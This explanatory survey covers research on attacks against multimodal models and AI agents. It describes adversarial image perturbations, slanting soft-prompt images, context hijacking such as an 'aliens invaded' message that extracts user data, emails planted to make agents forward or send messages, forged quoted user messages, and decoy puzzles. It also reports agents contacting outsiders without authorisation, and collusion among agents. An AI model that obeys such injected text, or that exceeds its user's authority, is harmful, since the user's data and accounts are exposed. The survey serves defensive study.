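Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, alter an image so that its embedding moves next to that of a text of the attacker's choice. Tingwei Zhang and Rishi Jha contributed comparably, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov are the other two authors. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security in 2024. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium*, Shmatikov suggested linking the work to René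 Magritte, whose paintings set images against words. For an image $x$ and target text $t$, with encoders $E_{img}$ and $E_{txt}$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(E_{img}(x+\delta),\,E_{txt}(t)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the most that any one colour value can change. A standard limit is 16/255, or 16 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

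In ImageBind, an open multi-modal embedding, unaltered photographs and their correct labels had an average similarity of only 0.29. Changing each colour value by at most one step raised the similarity to a random false label to 0.57, and ImageBind then assigned that label to 93% of images. With changes of up to 16 steps, the similarity was 0.96 and the attack succeeded every time.

The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim will do with the image, because every program built on the embedding receives only the vector. If that vector is close to the one for "wolf", a classifier, a search tool and an image generator all treat the picture as a wolf. Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested this with a generator that draws new pictures from ImageBind embeddings. A separate classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the pictures drawn from altered images. It recognised the correct subject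 in only 42% of those drawn from untouched images, because the generator itself was poor. The attack also worked on sounds and thermal images. When the researchers aligned thermal images of street scenes to the text "A criminal with a gun", about two thirds of a chatbot's descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the originals.

### How much access the attacker needs

Zhang, Jha and colleagues compared four levels of access, using image labelling as the common test.

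| What the attacker has | Success at image labelling |
|---|---|
| The target encoder's weights (white-box) | 100% on ImageBind and AudioCLIP |
| Only the weights of other encoders (transfer) | 100% on ImageBind, 90% on AudioCLIP |
| Only the ability to query the target | 98% on ImageBind, 100% on AudioCLIP, 30% on Amazon's Titan |
| Other encoders' weights and queries to the target (hybrid) | 42% on Amazon's Titan |

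With full access, success was above 99% for labelling sounds as well as images, once the perturbation was large enough.

The transfer attack used two models from OpenCLIP, a family of open image-and-text encoders. An image optimised against one of them fooled targets with a similar architecture but almost never fooled the others (0–1%). Images optimised against both models fooled both kinds of target. The choice of targets favoured the attack, though, because ImageBind and AudioCLIP both extend CLIP, the design that OpenCLIP reproduces. The 90% figure also applies to a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, and the illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version.

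Titan is a better test of a realistic attack because Amazon sells it as a closed service and the researchers knew nothing about its design. Only 3% of the illusions made with OpenCLIP worked on it unchanged. Refining each one with about 18,000 queries to Titan raised the success rate to 42%, at about $1.08 per image. The test used only 50 images, and this method succeeded on six more of them than queries alone did.

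Weaker access also limits the tasks on which the attack works. The query attack stopped as soon as an image received the wrong label, and the image generator almost never drew the attacker's target from images altered only that far. After the full 100,000 queries on ImageBind, the generator drew the target for 38% of images. An illusion that fools a classifier may therefore fail on other tasks. The claim that one altered input works on tasks unknown to the attacker is best supported for an attacker with full access.

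### Countermeasures and a reply

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. It cut the success rate of ordinary illusions from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When the researchers included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, the success rate after compression rose to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

The JPEG-resistant illusions also undermined anomaly detection, a defence that compares an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as blurred or flipped ones. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary images and 0.37 for basic illusions, which made the basic illusions easy to detect. For the JPEG-resistant illusions it was 0.78, close enough for their scores to overlap with those of ordinary images.

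*Certified robustness* would guarantee that any change below a fixed size barely moves the embedding. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found no suitable size. In their example, a large change left a picture looking the same while a smaller one turned it into a different picture, so a limit high enough to cover the first would also cover the second. They also expected training encoders on perturbed images to greatly reduce accuracy, but did not test this.

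*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposed rebuilding each image with a *variational autoencoder* before the encoder receives it. This model compresses a picture and reconstructs it with some randomness. The defence makes about ten reconstructions, runs the task on each and takes the most common answer. In tests with the ImageBind image generator, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 0%, or from 90% to 2% when counting any case where the attacker's label was among the classifier's top five guesses. With the defence, the correct label came first for 43% of attacked images and in the top five for 68%, about the same as for untouched images with no defence.

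JPEG compression also brought the attack down to 0% and 2% in this comparison, although the original paper had already shown how to evade JPEG. The autoencoder's clear advantage is in recovering the right answer, which JPEG did for only 25% of attacked images. Whether the autoencoder is more secure depends on how well it resists an attacker who knows about it. Akbarian and colleagues ran the attack through the autoencoder for 3,000 steps, and most attempts ended with a similarity to the target below 0.19. Without the defence, attacks had succeeded at an average similarity of 0.52. This is encouraging, but it covers one way of attacking one encoder, with fewer than half the 7,500 steps that the original white-box attack used.

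### Images that slant the answer

An illusion makes a model wrong about what a picture shows, and a user looking at the same picture may catch the error. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024), Tingwei Zhang, Collin Zhang, John Morris, Bagdasarian and Shmatikov aimed instead for answers that are correct about the picture but have a style or slant chosen by the attacker. For example, when a user asks about a chart of a share price, the model describes the actual chart in either hopeful or gloomy terms. The paper presents this as the counterpart of model spinning for unmodified models. The team first called the paper "Soft Prompts Go Hard" and presented it under its current title at USENIX Security in 2025.

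The attacker can't predict the user's question, so a single fixed reply wouldn't work. For each of 15 images, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them with the desired slant. They used 40% of the questions to find a perturbation that made the target model likely to give such answers, and the rest to test it. Because the sample answers were about the picture, the perturbation preserved the model's ability to discuss it. The result works as a *soft prompt*, a set of numbers that steers a model as a written instruction would but needn't correspond to any words.

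They tested twelve objectives on three open models. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of answers that met the objective with the untouched image, and the second is the share with the altered image. The figure in brackets is the share with the untouched image and the instruction written out, which a real attacker could not do.

| Objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
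| Positive tone | 18% → 44% (61%) | 13% → 41% (68%) | 11% → 43% (36%) |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% (16%) | 3% → 5% (25%) | 26% → 18% (2%) |
| Answer in Spanish | 0% → 80% (79%) | 0% → 21% (1%) | 0% → 37% (1%) |
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% (22%) | 0% → 18% (27%) | 0% → 27% (13%) |
| Add an advertisement | 0% → 51% (36%) | 0% → 33% (9%) | 0% → 49% (1%) |
| Add a malicious link | 0% → 22% (11%) | 0% → 25% (9%) | 0% → 31% (1%) |

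The altered images often did better than written instructions, most clearly with advertisements and links. The researchers suspect that training these models to describe pictures suppressed abilities of the underlying language model, and that the images restore them. But the paper's claim that the images achieved results comparable to written instructions for all twelve objectives is too generous. The negative slant barely worked on LLaVA and backfired on InstructBLIP. The models already met two other objectives, answering in English and answering formally, at least 94% of the time.

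ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture, compared with none for images made by an earlier jailbreaking method. The researchers did not test whether people find the slanted answers persuasive. The main tests allowed changes of up to 32 steps per colour value. Halving this limit to 16 reduced positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%.

Images made for one version of MiniGPT-4 also worked on four other open models, with average success rates of 39% for a positive tone and 33% for a negative one. These figures use the best of ten saved versions of each image, and an attacker who can't test on the victim's model might choose a worse one. The images had little effect on OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o, where positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%.

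JPEG compression cut positive answers on MiniGPT-4 to 23% and negative ones to 10%, close to the rates for unaltered images. DiffPure, which cleans an image with a generative model, worked about as well. The paper also lists random noise as an effective defence, but its results show 66% positive and 32% negative answers with noise added, so noise did not stop the attack. Confining the perturbation to a visible patch made the attack easier to notice but raised positive answers after JPEG compression to 52%. DiffPure still reduced them to 25%.

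### Tests on commercial models in 2026

Since then, attacks that make a model misrecognise a picture have transferred to closed models much better than those that give it instructions. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used essentially the illusions paper's transfer method in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a study from ETH Zurich. They altered eight photographs of historical events, including the Moon landing, so that several open CLIP models matched them more closely to the text "fake news". They then asked six widely used models whether the pictures were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and a Gemini 3 model in all of them. The attack was weaker on pictures with prominent text, which the models could read, and the added noise was sometimes visible.

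Newer models remained vulnerable. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, matched both the whole picture and small regions of it to a target image. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 image pairs on each of five commercial models. The attack made three versions of GPT-5.6 describe the target's subject in 56% to 61% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 76% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 81%. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate only slightly, from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of six defences left it at 58.7%.

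Hidden instructions remain less dependable. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich cite several studies in which image-based prompt injections transferred unreliably, which fits the GPT-4o result for self-interpreting images. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make transfer more reliable by combining the two approaches, adding a faint text overlay and moving the image's representation towards that of a picture of the written instruction. They report better results than existing methods on several closed models.

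The ETH Zurich team expects no general fix soon and suggests having models explain what they see. When an altered photograph made the chatbot Grok recommend a worn-out pair of shoes, Grok called them Air Jordans, which could alert the buyer. That check would not expose a self-interpreting image, because the model describes the picture correctly and the attacker supplies only the slant.

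## Bagdasarian's work on AI agents and what it took from Cornell Tech (2024–2026)

An *AI agent* is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, files or a browser. An altered picture can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but a misled agent can also delete the user's files or send them to a stranger. Bagdasarian began publishing on agents in 2024, at first with colleagues at Google. Shmatikov co-authored none of this work. Bagdasarian's two central papers on agents propose defences, and both draw on a theory of privacy from outside computer science.

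### Contextual integrity

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, an information flow is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. An agent booking a medical appointment may tell the doctor's office which medicines its user takes, but it would breach the norms if it told a restaurant the same thing while reserving a table, even though the sender, the subject and the information are unchanged. The terms matter too, since a doctor who receives the list in confidence may not pass it to an advertiser.

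A fixed list of secrets therefore won't work. The agent has to judge the setting before it answers, and an attacker can exploit this by lying about the setting.

### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) called such a lie *context hijacking* in *AirGapAgent*. The attacker is an outsider the agent has to deal with, such as a restaurant's booking service, and sends it a single message. The attacker knows the agent's instructions and what kinds of data it holds, but not the data themselves or the model's weights. In one example, the message told an agent booking a table that aliens had invaded and that it must reveal the user's age to save the Earth. The model's reasoning treated the story as true and the user's age as a small concession. Bagdasarian and colleagues consider the attack harder to stop than a jailbreak, because a model can refuse to explain bomb-making in every setting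 but should share a medical record in some.

Their defence splits the agent into two models. The first, the *minimiser*, reads the user's task $t$ and all the user's data $U$, and selects the items the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and receives only those items. If $q$ is the outsider's question, then

$$U_{min} = M(t,\,U), \qquad \text{reply} = A(q,\,t,\,U_{min})$$

The question $q$ does not appear in the first formula, so nothing the outsider writes can affect the selection. A convincing lie can still fool the second model, but that model can reveal only the selected data. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, the agent must ask the user. The name comes from the practice of protecting a computer by keeping it physically disconnected from other networks.

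The researchers tested the design on 20 invented users, each with 26 items of data, and eight tasks, such as visiting a doctor or choosing a film. The table shows the share of private items that each agent protected on the easier part of this dataset.

| Model | Ordinary agent, plain question | Ordinary agent, hijacking | AirGapAgent, plain question | AirGapAgent, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
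| Gemini Ultra | 94% | 45% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 38% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 31% | 97% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 35% | 96% | 91% |

The design also made agents less useful. With Gemini Ultra, the share of legitimate plain questions answered correctly fell from 99% to 89%, more than the "small" loss the paper describes. With GPT-4, it fell by less than a percentage point.

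The scoring counts an item as protected whenever the minimiser withheld it, even if the second model then guessed it from a list of options. The share of private items withheld is a more direct measure, and it averaged 90% on the full dataset. An outsider's lies can't lower that figure because the minimiser never sees the outsider's message. The minimiser withheld social security numbers every time, but names only 63% of the time and exercise hours 40%. When the researchers replaced the task description with a broad area such as health care, the average fell to 57%, so people who give their agents vague instructions would get much less protection.

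Gemini Ultra also wrote the user profiles and decided which items each task needed. The researchers inspected these decisions, but one still let a recruiter learn the user's holiday preferences. The results show that the separation works as intended, but they are weaker evidence that the minimiser's choices match what real users consider private.

### Conseca: a policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) extended the approach from data to actions. An agent that manages email or files can do damage without revealing any information. Fixed rules suit agents poorly, because a ban on deleting email stops an agent from clearing out junk, while permission to delete lets a deceived agent destroy something important. The paper's system, Conseca, instead writes a new policy for every task.

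When the user sets a task, a language model receives the request, the documentation for the agent's tools and some *trusted context*, which is information the developer believes outsiders can't tamper with, such as email addresses and folder names. The model never receives the text of incoming emails. It writes a policy stating which tool calls the agent may make, under what conditions and why. The agent then starts work, and an ordinary program checks each action it proposes against the policy. Hidden instructions that deceive the agent don't affect this check. If the program blocks an action, it returns the reason and the agent can try something else.

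In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to get her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. Conseca produces this policy:

| Action | Allowed? | Conditions | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | The sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent" | The task requires replies to urgent work emails |
| Delete an email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

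Such a policy can go wrong when its condition doesn't match its stated reason. In the example, the stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of known work addresses, but the condition only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address, so a message to someone@work.com.example.org would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that reasons and conditions match, and suggest a simpler language for writing conditions.

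They tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that banned every change. To test security, they planted one email asking the reader to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These results are promising, but the security test was very small, with only one planted email.

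Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limits of the design. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants. The policy-writer can't read untrusted text, so it can't predict what an agent should do when the user tells it to follow whatever instructions are in a manager's email. Conseca also judges actions one at a time, so it would not detect a flood of a hundred emails that are each harmless.

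### Adoption at Google

Google now uses the design as a semantic policy engine in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Google announced the platform in April 2026 (Toback, 2026, *Google's Enterprise Agent Platform*).

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes an engine that examines every tool call an agent proposes and blocks those that conflict with the user's request or the organisation's rules. If a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, for example, the engine stops an agent from refunding an $89 order. The overview mentions neither Conseca nor its authors, so the connection rests on the university's statement. It is plausible, since Bagdasarian works part-time at Google and Tsai was there when they wrote the paper.

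Google's product keeps Conseca's idea of checking each action against the user's purpose, but not the deterministic check on which Conseca's resistance to prompt injection depends. In Conseca, a model writes exact conditions before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code enforces them. In Google's engine, administrators write rules in plain English, and a language model judges each proposed call using input that includes the conversation history. If that history contains text from an outsider, the text might mislead that model as well as the agent. The wording of the rules also affects the verdicts, and Google advises against weak phrases such as "Try to avoid" in Google Cloud's *Best practices*.

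The university also reports that, according to Bagdasarian, OpenAI confirmed the AirGapAgent attack in its work on prompt-injection defences. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which is consistent with the AirGapAgent paper's comparison of context hijacking to phishing.

### New attacks and test environments

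At Massachusetts, Bagdasarian and his students have also looked for new ways to attack agents. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy puzzles in the material that a reasoning model reads. The model works through the puzzles and still gives the expected answer, so the user notices nothing, but the extra computation costs money. The attack made the model's reasoning up to 46 times longer, and common defences were largely ineffective. Another paper, published at USENIX Security in 2026, describes how the network activity of research agents running on a user's own machine can leak the user's prompts and personal traits.

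Other projects study groups of agents. Terrarium (2025) is a test environment built around a *blackboard*, a shared space where agents post and read messages. Colosseum (2026) checks for collusion among agents that should be cooperating, and Bagdasarian reports that it has found new signs of it. He and Shlomo Zilberstein also have funding for a method that would let agents judge how far to trust one another, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Eugene Bagdasarian*.

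With Natalie Brigham, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner, Bagdasarian developed Janus, a framework for comparing ways of asking people what their agents may do. They used it to evaluate six designs for a permission assistant, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, and will present the results in May 2027.

### Why agents may always be fooled

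Most defences against prompt injection try to make models ignore instructions hidden in data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this approach misses the harder cases. Suppose someone emails a request for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. An agent handling the request needs to know whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such statements, it will ignore genuine approvals too.

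They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The test was hard for the detectors because they look for phrases such as "ignore all instructions", which neither version contained. More surprisingly, SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection, replied to 88% of the emails that claimed this authority when the user had asked only for a summary, compared with 54% for the original Llama. Both models resisted older attacks, sending nothing in response to 4,300 injections written by people.

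In the strongest attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails designed to make another copy of itself send a message without the user's permission. The attacking model could read the target's instructions and revise each email up to 15 times. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Its most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%.

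Agents also made mistakes when nobody was attacking them. Some email threads combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models stopped making the mistake.

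The argument that other failures will remain is short. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is proper, and in the other an attacker has faked everything the agent can't check. The agent must act with the same probability $p$ in both, so

$$\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses a proper action}} + \underbrace{p}_{\text{carries out the attack}} = 1$$

An agent that cannot tell two situations apart can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. This reasoning is sound, but it does not establish how often such pairs of situations occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that this depends on what a particular agent can verify, and they expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy. Refuting that prediction would require an agent that works on varied tasks with little supervision and can check every claim its actions depend on, without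 refusing much legitimate work. The experiments don't rule out such an agent, because the email agents they tested had no way to check who had written a quoted message. A cryptographic signature would expose the forged messages, but it would not verify another claim the paper considers, that an important client is about to leave.

Other researchers expect more from system design. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues say in the title of their paper on CaMeL, their own system, that it defeats prompt injections "by design". As Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, CaMeL keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted text. The plan is a restricted program, and a special interpreter tracks data from outsiders and blocks forbidden uses of it. The argument for such systems is that code enforces the rules however persuasive the attacker is, so nobody has to build a model that can't be fooled.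 Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that full isolation also blocks actions that depend on true statements from outside.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A system can guarantee that an agent takes only permitted actions, but not that each permitted action is right in the circumstances. Alice's policy, for instance, allows a reply to a colleague who falsely claims that a request is urgent. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work an agent can do within limits strict enough to be safe, and existing tests provide little evidence on this. OpenAI is also cautious and considers deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

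In a Bluesky thread, Bagdasarian (2025) called the problems of agent privacy and security "unsolvable in general", but recommended policies for each situation, applied through both the model's own reasoning and outside checks. His open questions included how to know what is appropriate, and who is right when several agents interact.

### How much came from the work with Shmatikov

On his website, Bagdasarian credits contextual integrity for AirGapAgent and Conseca. Neither the website nor the papers present either design as growing out of the backdoor research. The reference lists of AirGapAgent, Conseca and the 2026 paper with Abdelnabi include nothing by Shmatikov, although Bagdasarian and Shmatikov had published on prompt injection in 2023. The closest Bagdasarian comes to linking his earlier and later work is the title of a March 2025 keynote listed on his CV, "Dangers in Inference-heavy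 AI Pipelines: Embeddings and Reasonings", which pairs the subject of the adversarial illusions paper with that of OverThink.

Comparing the papers suggests more continuity, mainly in the attacks. OverThink preserves the right answer, much as a good backdoor preserves accuracy on the main task, so the victim has little reason to investigate. The Massachusetts work on biased image generators continued the backdoor research directly, and in 2026 Bagdasarian co-authored an attack on the pipelines that train robots. Conseca, like the 2020 defence against malicious training code, sets a trusted standard in advance and has a program compare every step with it. But this idea is old in computer security, and the AirGapAgent paper cites a 1972 report for its own version, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Shmatikov influenced the designs.

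Ancile is a closer precedent. Bagdasarian built this system in 2019 with Estrin, Fred Schneider and others, but not Shmatikov. It enforces *use-based privacy*, which restricts what an application may do with personal data as well as who may obtain it. AirGapAgent and Conseca likewise limit data and actions to a purpose and enforce the limit outside the model that might misbehave. The AirGapAgent paper doesn't cite Ancile, but it cites earlier work by Schneider on enforcing security policies. Contextual integrity is also connected to Cornell Tech through Nissenbaum, a professor there. She founded its Digital Life Initiative, which gave Bagdasarian a fellowship in 2019.

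His Google colleagues are the other likely source. All seven of his co-authors on AirGapAgent worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and two of them, Peter Kairouz and Marco Gruteser, had already written a paper with him and Estrin on collecting location data privately. The paper on AirGapAgent credits Bagdasarian with leading its conceptualisation and Ren Yi with leading the experiments, so he did not simply take the idea from them. His research with Shmatikov may have helped him form these ties, since he gave a talk at Google on their paper about adapting federated models to individual users while he was an intern there in June 2020. On this evidence, Shmatikov's influence is clearest in how Bagdasarian attacks AI systems, while the agent defences draw more on Estrin's group, Nissenbaum's theory and Google.

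Shmatikov and Rishi Jha have since turned to agents as well. The ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists their 2026 work on breaking and repairing defences for multi-agent systems. It also lists a 2025 paper on the geometry of embeddings that they wrote with Collin Zhang and John Morris, who both co-wrote the self-interpreting images paper.
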